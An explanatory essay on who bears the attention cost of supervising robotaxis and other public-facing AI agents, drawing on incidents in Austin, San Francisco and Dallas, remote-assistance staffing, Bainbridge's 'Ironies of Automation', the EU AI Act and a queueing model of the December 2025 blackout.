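# Who pays the attention cost of supervising AI agents deployed among the public

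## What is the attention cost of an AI agent, and who can end up paying it?

AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks with little or no human direction, and a growing number work among the general public. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, delivery robots share pavements with pedestrians, and software agents write to people who have never heard of the companies that deploy them. These systems usually need no help, but when one gets stuck, a person has to notice, work out what is wrong and fix it. That person is sometimes a firefighter or a pedestrian with no connection to the company. The attention cost of an AI agent is the time and concentration people spend on this work, including the time they need afterwards to refocus on what they were doing.

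*Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, a Bloomberg report (Carlson and Lung, 2026), describes a small example from Los Angeles in 2025. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo robotaxi during a six-minute ride home late at night. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, he was still asleep in the car. A remote assistant called to him repeatedly through the speakers, got no answer and phoned 911. Kasendar woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

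Kasendar, the user, lost part of a night to the nap and had a fright. The incident also took up the time of the operator's remote assistant and of public employees, here a fire crew and whoever took the 911 call. The operator is the company or person that deploys the agent and benefits from it. No passers-by were involved, but in other cases agents take up their time too. Motor1's story *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two motionless Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before calling the police.

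A bystander is anyone who neither operates the agent nor chose to use it but has to deal with it anyway. This includes passers-by, and it also includes salaried firefighters. Answering calls is a firefighter's job, but the city pays the salary, the firefighter had no say in the deployment, and an hour spent on a sleeping robotaxi passenger is an hour that nobody else in the city can use. Whether work counts as bystander attention depends on who bears its cost, not on the task. Carlson and Lung mention that robotaxi companies pay nearby gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. A pedestrian who shuts the same door unpaid is giving bystander attention, but the gig worker is not, because the company pays for the work.

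### Noticing, judging, acting, recovering

A filmed incident illustrates the four parts of attention cost. In early 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways across the road in the middle of a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes the sequence from a bystander's video. A woman noticed the problem and pleaded with the car to go. A man judged that somebody would have to get into it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and acted. He scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, gained access after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving and steer the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police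 said there were no serious consequences.

The footage doesn't show people returning to their tasks. Any interruption is followed by a resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the first step of the resumed task. An officer at a mass shooting presumably had a task to resume, so a count that stops when the car moves underestimates the attention used. To illustrate with invented head counts, if two passers-by, two ambulance crew and one officer each gave the car three minutes, a three-minute blockage would take 15 person-minutes, excluding resumption lag.

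The four parts can differ a lot in size. Waking Kasendar took almost no effort once somebody stood next to him, but judging whether he needed help took much more. A passenger who does not respond to a loudspeaker may be ill, and first responders (police officers, firefighters, paramedics and the dispatchers who send them) have to assume the worst. A fire crew therefore went out to check on him, which a person in the front seat could have done by shaking his shoulder. Austin had 99 emergency calls of this kind in Waymo's first nine months there, enough that the city's police and firefighters call them "sleepers". These calls usually turn out to be false alarms.

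### Why the cost stays out of the accounts

Kasendar's ride cost $8, and the hour and the fire crew added nothing to the fare, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, which carries the same Bloomberg report. In an ordinary taxi, the driver would have woken him, and the fare pays the driver. Without a driver, the fare no longer covered that attention, and the fire department supplied some of it instead. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it and that its price leaves out. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing.

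Attention is an easy externality to overlook. The loss is spread over many people in small amounts, few of them lose enough to complain about, and nobody bills for it. Even writers who look for robotaxi externalities can miss it. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, proposes a full scheme of externality regulation, and its abstract lists pollution, congestion, wear on infrastructure and privacy risks, but not attention.

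Operators do measure the attention they get from their own paid staff. In a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies, Waymo wrote that it tracks how often its cars ask remote staff for help, by city and time of day, so that it can staff the work adequately. It did not give the numbers. The office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo argues that the raw count means little because the car resolves most requests before a human answers. That is a reasonable point about how autonomous the cars are, but it doesn't show how much help they need from people the companies don't employ. The companies publish even less about that help, and TTNews notes that they report no statistics on sleeping riders or emergencies during rides.

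Waymo charges passengers a $50 cleaning fee if they report their own spill and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. So charging people for the attention they take from others is feasible, at least where the company has both parties' accounts and a reason to care.

One objection is that this counts only the attention robotaxis use, not the attention they save. Waymo claims in its letter that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles, and each avoided crash saves a crew a call. Robotaxis could well save first responders more attention than they use, but most of the figures needed to check this are not public. Even if they do, the operator could still reduce the sleeper calls without making the cars any less safe, and a crash avoided across town does not compensate the woman stuck behind two Waymos.

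### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives the classic reason to doubt that the attention cost will fade as the technology improves. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers often give little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

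These leftover jobs are hard to do well. Manual skill fades without use. People learn how a process behaves by working with it and getting feedback, so those who only watch lose that knowledge or never acquire it. Even a skilled controller needs a current picture of what the process is doing, and Bainbridge noted that some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build one. Someone who has to step in without warning must make decisions with minimal information. By then something has already gone wrong, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

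Robotaxis fit the pattern fairly well. Waymo says in its letter that requests for remote help per mile have fallen materially over time. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars are spreading to 15 US cities and keep meeting situations they have no script for. Total requests can still rise if miles grow faster than the rate per mile falls, and the remaining requests will tend to involve unusual situations.

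Bainbridge was writing about employees, however, and the paper's remedies depend on that. An employer can schedule simulator practice, have workers take manual control for part of each shift and redesign the displays. A badly designed job also hurts the employer, through errors and absenteeism. None of this applies to pedestrians, each of whom will meet a stuck robotaxi perhaps once in several years. As the cars become more reliable, the people who have to deal with a stuck one will have had less practice.

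Some of Bainbridge's argument applies poorly here. Moving a car or waking a sleeper is much easier than stabilising a chemical plant, and can go wrong even when nobody's skills have faded. Many of the tasks left to people are hard for the machine but trivial for anyone on the spot with hands, a key and permission. Bainbridge's remark about shutdown is probably more useful. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the obvious response to a fault is to do it automatically. A robotaxi that stops when its software cannot proceed follows this advice, and stopping is cheap for the operator, but the stopped car was the problem for the ambulance in Austin.

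### A bystander compared with a trained overseer

The EU AI Act describes fairly precisely what a person needs to supervise a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring, education or migration. *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. *Article 26* requires whoever deploys the system to ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

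These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Act also leaves motor vehicles largely to separate vehicle-approval rules, so even in Europe the two articles are better read as a standard for judging robotaxis than as law that binds them.

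The passers-by in Austin met almost none of that standard. They may have been competent drivers, but they had no training on the car, no evident authority to drive it away, and nobody from Waymo talking them through it. The stop function in Article 14 would not have helped them either, because they needed the car to move.

First responders fall in between. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person, at over 150 agencies, and the Austin officer had both the authority to move the car and a specialist to help him. But the training is specific to one company. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told Bloomberg that a firefighter on a four-minute response won't look up which company's vehicle is in the way and how it works. Even an officer with training, authority and support is still doing the operator's work on the city's time. Whether first responders are equipped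 for this work is a separate question from whether it is wrong to use them for it without their agreement.

### The escalation ladder

Escalation means passing a problem from the agent to a person, or from one person to another. For a robotaxi the usual order has four rungs:

1. The agent itself. A Waymo car that meets an ambiguous situation sends out a request for advice, keeps control of the driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before a human replies.
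2. Remote assistance, meaning operator staff who answer the agent's requests from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put about 70 of them on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars or so. They do not watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police, riders and towing.
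3. The operator's field staff. An older help page from Waymo promises that a Roadside Assistance worker in a yellow vest will reach a stranded rider within a few minutes and drive them to their destination.
4. First responders or passers-by.

The operator provides the attention for everything down to the third rung. Problems don't always move down the rungs in order. In the published account of Kasendar's night, the call went straight from remote assistance to 911, with no mention of field staff. In Austin, strangers on the bottom rung noticed the problem first, and the officer had to work up the ladder to reach Waymo.

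The design of a system partly determines whether remote staff can fix a problem or someone at the scene has to. Waymo's remote staff cannot drive its cars, except with a tool for moving a car off a high-speed road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the company had never used that tool outside training. If a Waymo will not move, somebody has to walk up to it. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff can take over and drive at up to 10 mph, which in principle lets them clear a blocked lane. Waymo says it rules this out because remote driving is far more sensitive to connection delays. A rule that pushed companies towards remote driving to spare bystanders could therefore make the cars less safe.

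More field staff would avoid that trade-off, but they cost the company money, and the fourth rung mostly does not. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing that the city's responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, Futurism reported. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Bloomberg that the company loses much of its reason to act when someone else is there to take responsibility. It still has some reason to act, because a car that sits for an hour with a sleeping passenger earns no fares.

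## How does a robotaxi's problem become a job for first responders?

Robotaxi problems reach first responders in three everyday ways: a passenger does not wake up, a car gets stuck in the road, or a car ends up at the scene of an unrelated emergency. The operator employs people to handle these problems, but the work passes to first responders mostly because the operator's staff are on the phone and the problem needs someone at the car.

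### The passenger who does not answer

Waymo divides its remote staff between those who help the car and those who help the rider. The team that helps riders is called Rider Support, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the safety plan the company filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator of robotaxi services. Its agents usually answer passengers within a minute. They can also contact passengers first if the car's diagnostics suggest a need, such as an unbuckled seat belt. When a passenger seems to be asleep, remote staff speak through the car's speakers and look through the interior cameras, according to TTNews. If the passenger still does not respond, company protocols often require a call to 911.

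On camera, a deep sleeper can look much like someone who has collapsed, and the agent cannot reach into the car to check. Under Waymo's plan, Rider Support contacts 911 if a rider who appears to have a medical problem needs emergency services. The plan's chapter on adverse events has a heading for belongings left behind but none for sleeping riders, so a sleeper presumably counts as a medical case until someone shows otherwise.

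The dispatcher who takes the call knows even less than the agent. Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (EMS), said that dispatchers in Austin treat the call as a possible heart attack if the agent cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. The crew opens the door and usually wakes somebody up. Patterson said that only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

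Austin recorded 99 sleeper calls in Waymo's first nine months there, so 3% would be about three people. *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a presentation to a city commission, put Waymo's Austin fleet at more than 100 cars. Very roughly, that is an average of at most one sleeper call per car in nine months, and the emergency services got one about every three days.

San Francisco seems to get more of these incidents than Austin. Austin officials said at a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 in 2025, or nearly five a week. San Francisco itself gave Bloomberg no figures despite repeated requests, and the two cities may not count the same thing.

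These calls are rare per ride. Waymo wrote in January 2026 that it was giving millions of rides a quarter across the San Francisco Peninsula and greater Los Angeles, so 250 calls in a year is almost certainly fewer than one per thousand rides. But a fire department has to staff for the total number of calls, which will grow with the number of rides unless the share of rides that end in a call falls.

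Agents should still call despite the 3% figure, because the roughly three people in Austin who needed a hospital may have looked like the other 96 on camera. Sending one of Waymo's own roadside workers would spare the fire crew, but a passenger whose heart has stopped cannot wait for one. A smaller response is easier to justify when the agent knows that the passenger is breathing. A camera or sensor good enough to confirm this would take many calls out of the heart attack category, and a roadside worker could then wake the passenger. The city could also send fewer people to every sleeper call, which is roughly what Patterson told the council he would like, but it would then bear the risk of getting the occasional serious case wrong.

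The same checks also catch real emergencies. In December 2025 a passenger on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car had detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that the cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond. That seems plausible when the passenger can talk, but if she can't, a driver could at least check whether she is breathing.

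Operators have known about the problem for years. In 2023, three San Francisco public bodies complained to the California Public Utilities Commission about such calls from Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors. Digital Trends reported that Cruise staff had called 911 three times in a couple of months because a rider did not answer over the car's voice link. Police and firefighters arrived to find nothing worse than a sleeping passenger. San Francisco's reported total of calls for 2025 is more than 80 times that number.

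Waymo may have made progress since. PureSource News, an unsigned news digest, reports that the company says it cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. The digest doesn't give the original number of calls or the period over which they fell, so the claim deserves little weight until Waymo publishes both.

### The car that will not move

Operators can try to deal with a stuck car themselves before it becomes anybody else's job. Remote staff look at the camera feeds, work out why the car has stopped and try to help the software get past the obstruction, for example by rerouting the car or assisting with a multi-point turn. They can also play messages to people outside the car, including one in Waymo's plan that apologises for not moving and says "help is on the way". That help is a Roadside Assistance worker or a tow truck, and either may have to get through the traffic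 the car is holding up.

Meanwhile, people nearby may call 911, as they would about any dangerous obstruction. The City of Austin advises residents on its website to do this if an autonomous vehicle creates a dangerous situation, and to use the city's 311 line or contact the company about anything less urgent. The advice is sensible because a caller can't know how soon the operator's worker will arrive, but it also means the police can hear about a stuck car while the operator is still trying to free it. In other cases nobody calls, and an ambulance finds the robotaxi in its way.

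After an officer scans the car's QR code and reaches Waymo's hotline, the company's Event Response Team must still authorise the switch to manual mode before the officer can move the car. Some such lock is probably necessary, because otherwise anyone could drive off in an empty robotaxi. But how long the officer is held up then depends on how quickly Waymo answers, and one emergency caller spent 53 minutes on hold during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

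First responders have done this work since at least 2023. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) quotes fire department reports on two incidents that September. In one, people and cars leaving an amphitheatre "confused" five Cruise vehicles, which got stuck in a closed intersection. Firefighters called the company's number for first responders, took manual control and steered the cars out. "Not fast, but it worked," according to the report. Four days earlier, after a suspected drunk driver had hit a Cruise car, Cruise employees could not switch it to manual mode, and a tow truck had to come.

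First responders have continued to deal with stalled robotaxis since Cruise's left the road. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body camera video of a Dallas County deputy constable who had to drive a Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. The car was empty, so there was no passenger to ask for help or explain why it was there. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers there frequently get calls to assist stalled robotaxis (SFist, 2026). The city's Traffic Management Center began flagging residents' complaints about "unplanned stops" (Futurism, 2026), so public staff also do some of the work of spotting problems.

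Having field staff ready does not always solve the problem. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said Waymo had a team for the 4 July 2026 fireworks that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. The city's emergency centre still received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show. Several had run out of battery, tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency department cited by The Star. Waymo said the traffic problems had a number of causes, that its cars had "contributed" to them, and that its roadside team had worked with the authorities to clear them.

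### Sixth Street in Austin, 1 March 2026

The bystander's video from the Austin mass shooting shows an officer freeing a Waymo in under three minutes, but it covers only part of what happened. The first 911 call came in at 1:58 am, according to The Austin Chronicle. Police and paramedics were at the bar within 57 seconds. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route, Patterson told a joint meeting of two city council committees in April.

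Axios reported that the car had got stuck balancing two tasks at once. The police officer who came to move it during a mass shooting also had to explain the emergency to Waymo's operator. ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* describes him telling the operator that the car had to move because there was an active shooter situation.

Minutes after the first blockage, there was another nearby. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets, and they found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Matt Holmes, a fire battalion chief, said firefighters and police tried to wave the cars through for several minutes, over several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

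In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), EMS spokesperson Christa Stedman said on the day of the shooting that a car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access, without significantly affecting patient care. According to CBS News, EMS chief Robert Luckritz told reporters that he did not believe it had affected any patient's outcome, and he pointed to the 57-second response time. He is probably right about the outcome, since other crews were already there. But that was the response time of the first units, which arrived before the Waymo stopped on Nueces, so it doesn't show how the ambulance behind the Waymo was affected. The city's later reassurance, as the Chronicle reports it, also concerned the car on Nueces rather than the queue at Guadalupe.

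Waymo has told its side mostly in private. *Austin 6th Street shooting* quotes its statement to FOX 7 Austin that it was "dedicated to learning from this situation". Council members invited the company to the April meeting, but it sent nobody. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Axios beforehand that such a forum was probably not the best way to discuss the details, and that the city already had a direct line to the company. City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists Patterson, Holmes, a police lieutenant and a transport official as the speakers for one briefing on the problem. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had given officials a detailed, confidential overview and would improve its emergency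 procedures. The overview may have been more useful to the city than public testimony, but outsiders cannot compare Waymo's timings for the second blockage with the firefighters' account.

### The car at an emergency scene

The cars at Guadalupe did not respond to the people whose directions had replaced the normal rules of the road. As far as public accounts show, the cars had not broken down.

Austin tries to prevent this by keeping robotaxis away from serious incidents. When one begins, the city's dispatch system automatically emails the companies, and the city expects them to geofence an area of 1,000 feet around the scene for an hour, which means their software keeps the cars out. This takes almost none of the responders' attention, because the email is automatic and the operator does the rest. On 1 March the geofence was not set up quickly, and Patterson said it was "significantly smaller"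 than the city expected. Waymo has since changed its requirements for significant events to match or exceed the city's request, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*.

Even a prompt geofence doesn't cover every emergency or remove the cars already inside it. The city sends the email when it expects many responders, so it may not send one for a minor crash or a small fire. In those cases, Waymo relies on the car itself, which it designs to detect emergency scenes from a distance and turn away. When one car meets an unplanned road closure, the company can also quickly route the rest of the fleet elsewhere, according to its safety plan. But on Sixth Street, several more cars got into trouble within minutes of the first.

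When a robotaxi arrives at a scene, an officer will usually try to wave it through. Human drivers know to follow an officer's hand signals over a red light. William White, an Austin police lieutenant, said the department has seen the cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, and that they comply more with traffic signals than with officers. Police in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco made similar complaints when the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) interviewed them and Austin police. PERF found that the vehicles do not always respond appropriately to an officer directing traffic and struggle with irregular street closures.

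If waving fails, the officer has to deal with the car individually. Waymo's staff can play a message through the outside speakers asking police to approach the front window and speak with a company representative. That is reasonable for a single car on a quiet street, but to comply, an officer in the middle of a junction has to stop directing everyone else. Measuring only the length of the blockage misses this effect on other drivers.

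Holmes said that a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin in October 2025, backed over a hose line and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. A human driver would presumably have noticed the hose or heard firefighters shouting. Holmes said such incidents compromise firefighters' tactics and safety.

Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* draws on a WIRED report about a private meeting between federal regulators and first responders from Austin and San Francisco. Officials from the two cities say that both the cars' behaviour and Waymo's response during emergencies improved early on and then got worse. A rising number of complaints would not by itself show that the cars' behaviour had deteriorated, because more cars on the road would produce more incidents even if each car behaved exactly as before. The officials are well placed to notice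 a decline, but nobody outside Waymo can check it without a count of incidents per mile or per emergency scene.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, sided with the responders in a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July. NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference, in which cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that a car that cannot handle them has a "functional insufficiency".

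If emergency scenes are an ordinary part of city driving, then handling them is part of the product, and a firefighter who moves a robotaxi is doing part of the operator's job. A city might reasonably help out occasionally if such scenes were rare, as it does when a lorry sheds its load.

The letter is weaker as evidence of the problem's size. It refers to "multiple instances" without counting them and names no company, although Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies the company as Waymo. The letter also doesn't mention sleeping passengers. Morrison promised meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. When Axios wrote about the letter a week later, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, it was unclear what penalty a company would face, and Waymo declined to comment.

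### Training the people who move the cars

Apart from improving its software, Waymo addresses these problems mainly by training first responders. It says it has trained about 35,000 in person, including more than 11,500 in California by January 2026. The sessions cover how to deal with the car safely and how to reach the company quickly. Waymo also employs former first responders and says it has adopted suggestions from current ones.

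The training appears to work. The officer on Nueces Street knew to scan the code, and Stedman credited him with following established protocol. A responder without that knowledge would probably have taken longer. But training doesn't reduce the number of incidents, and it takes up responders' time too. Responders also need separate training for each company, and Bray's presentation listed five companies with vehicles in Austin in August 2025.

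Holmes said in April that the Austin fire department had offered to help Waymo train its cars by setting up hose lines and intersections and giving hand signals, but that the company had "yet to take us up on that". Waymo may well rehearse these situations on its own test tracks or in simulation. Still, an afternoon with a real fire crew seems a small effort compared with several minutes of failed hand signals at a mass shooting. Any improvement would also carry over to every car in the fleet, an advantage that teaching 35,000 people to work around the software lacks.

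### What nobody has counted

Operators publish no totals, so the available figures come from people who were collecting other data. Austin's public dashboard listed 248 incidents between 2023 and April 2026. That total covers all companies and combines collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police. The city relies on submitted reports and does not independently verify them, so the dashboard will miss unreported incidents and may include some that were not the car's fault.

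CNN (2026) searched calls for service, police reports and council meetings in several cities and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had trouble handling everyday situations. It also noted that federal and state rules do not require the company to fully track near misses and other safety issues. Waymo replied that it safely completes more than half a million rides a week. CNN's count and Waymo's reply are compatible, since a few hundred incidents are a tiny fraction of that many rides, but the ride total doesn't show how many rides took up an ambulance crew's time.

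Human drivers also block ambulances, ignore officers and break down in junctions, so even a complete count of robotaxi incidents would need a comparison with them. The figures from Austin, San Francisco and NHTSA include no such comparison, so they cannot establish that robotaxis get in responders' way more often than ordinary taxis do. Calls about sleeping passengers are the clearest exception, since a taxi driver can usually wake a passenger without a fire crew.

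## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

A city can tolerate the occasional stuck robotaxi, but a surge, when many agents need help at once for the same reason, is much harder to handle. San Francisco had one on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights and Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its remote staff could answer them.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

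The power cut began with a fire at a substation belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with state regulators the following month.

Traffic signals began to go dark around noon. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for the first few hours this worked without notable trouble. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for an answer. At about 5 pm these requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed most of the service the next day.

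The confirmation step dated from when the fleet was smaller. Waymo introduced it out of caution during early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's blog post about the outage. That makes sense, since remote assistants can easily spare a few seconds per car when only a few cars need help. Waymo also says that its cars can confidently recognise dead signals in most contexts. If so, many of the requests that evening may have been unnecessary, because the cars could have crossed safely without an answer.

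Several outside experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out the cellular connection between the cars and the remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered that as one of three guesses. The others were that the cars had rejected the advice they got, or that Waymo managed its queue of requests badly when there were too many. Waymo's account is closest to the last of these. It also fits the company's figure that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which would be surprising if the connection had failed for hours. Patchy coverage could still have slowed some of the answers.

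Meanwhile, the city could not get through to Waymo. Staff at the Department of Emergency Management called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, including the call that spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

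The hotline is meant to be a backup for when remote staff have not managed to free a car. Waymo later told the city that the surge in the cars' requests had also delayed hotline answers, so both failed at the same time.

### What the published numbers count

Reports of the blackout use several figures that sound as if they measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 pm |
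| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more, in that area and period, that the car could not end without outside help |
| At least 63 | Cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand |
| 2 | Cars that first responders moved themselves, as far as Waymo knows |
| Over 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 53 minutes | The time one city employee spent on hold |

The widely repeated figure of about 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops. SFCTA's summary presents it as a count of vehicles, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time. The 829 that entered the outage area averaged roughly two stops each. The number of retrievals is also consistent with a count of stops. If the car drove on after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, at most 63 stops could have needed a retrieval, and SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Some of the retrieved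 cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so not all 63 were blocking a road.

The count of stops is a poor measure of the disruption. It includes cars that waited in ordinary traffic jams, and Waymo says it can't always tell without a manual review whether a car needed help. It also leaves out a car that held up a junction for 90 seconds. Most importantly, it doesn't show how long the stops lasted, and Waymo's filing gave no durations even though the regulator asked for them. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stops would total just over 53 hours, but the real total could be several times higher.

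The 7,000 crossings also need careful interpretation because they cover the whole day, including the first five hours, which went well. On average, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo says was not the case. A car that reached a dark junction at 5:30 pm was probably much more likely to stop than that average suggests.

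The city and the company also differ on how many cars first responders moved. Waymo knows of two. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said responders had to move many. Waymo's figure covers cars that responders switched to manual mode and drove away, so it would leave out a car that an officer spent ten minutes directing traffic around. Driving the cars away was probably a small part of the attention they required, and the 31 phone calls may well have taken longer.

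At a regulator's conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the number three weeks later, but said it still claimed confidentiality for similar data in its quarterly reports.

### Why staffing for a normal day fails on the worst one

Ordinary requests for help are mostly unrelated. One car meets a double-parked lorry, and another finds a closed road. In a large fleet, random ups and downs in demand largely cancel out, so an operator that staffs somewhat above its average demand will rarely fall behind. But in a blackout, every car in the area meets the same problem within the same few hours, so their requests rise together instead of averaging out.

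In this invented example, an operator has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff. Each request takes one staff member one minute, and the car stands still from its request until it gets an answer.

On a normal day, each car asks for help once per 100 minutes of driving:

1. If M cars are moving, they make M/100 requests a minute.
2. Each request takes a minute to answer, so M/100 cars are standing still at any time.
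3. Moving and stationary cars add up to 1,000, so M + M/100 = 1,000, which gives M ≈ 990.

About 10 cars, or 1% of the fleet, are stopped, and 10 of the 20 staff are busy, so the operator seems to have twice the staff it needs.

In a blackout, each car asks once per 20 minutes of driving:

1. To keep up, the operator would need M + M/20 = 1,000, or M ≈ 952. The other 48 cars would each be getting an answer, so this takes about 48 staff.
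2. It has 20 staff, who clear 20 requests a minute.
3. The queue stops growing only when the moving cars make no more than 20 requests a minute. That happens when M/20 = 20, so M = 400.
4. The other 600 cars stand still. At 20 answers a minute, each of them waits 600/20 = 30 minutes.

When requests per minute of driving rose fivefold, the number of stationary cars rose about sixtyfold. Most of that increase comes after the staff reach their limit. If each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, twice the normal rate, the 20 staff can barely keep up. If each car asks once every 40 minutes, 200 cars stand still for ten minutes each.

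The queue also grows quickly. At the start, about 50 requests a minute come in and 20 get answers. The number of moving cars after t minutes is roughly 400 + 590e^(−t/20), so about 140 cars are stationary after five minutes and about 560 after 55 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests spiked, although its real queue may not have followed this curve.

One six-hour surge like this a year would raise the average number of staff needed over the year only from 9.90 to 9.93, so an operator that looks only at averages would hardly notice the problem.

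### What the example leaves out

Some of the simplifications make the example too pessimistic. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers, which would shorten the queue a lot. An operator can also take cars off the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis or bring in more staff if necessary. In the example, 20 staff could keep up with 420 cars, so parking the other 580 in time would prevent the queue. But this would strand passengers and people waiting for a ride, and a car that is already stuck can't easily park.

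Other simplifications make the example too optimistic. It assumes that a car drives off as soon as it gets its answer, but Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A car can't act on its answer while another stuck Waymo is in front of it, so the order in which staff take requests matters. Smith suggested that bad queue management could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Random variation also means that exactly 48 staff would still sometimes fall behind.

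The example also counts only the time of the operator's staff. When 600 cars each stand still for half an hour, some people will honk, some will call 911, and some police officers will call the hotline. The calculation leaves out the time this takes from bystanders and police.

Nobody outside the companies can replace the example's invented request rates with real ones, because the companies did not disclose theirs even to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The example's staffing of one assistant for every 50 cars is close to Waymo's, which had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter to the senator. Probably fewer than 70 could have answered questions about dark signals, because the total includes the Event Response Team and assistants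 can take only the types of request Waymo has certified them to handle.

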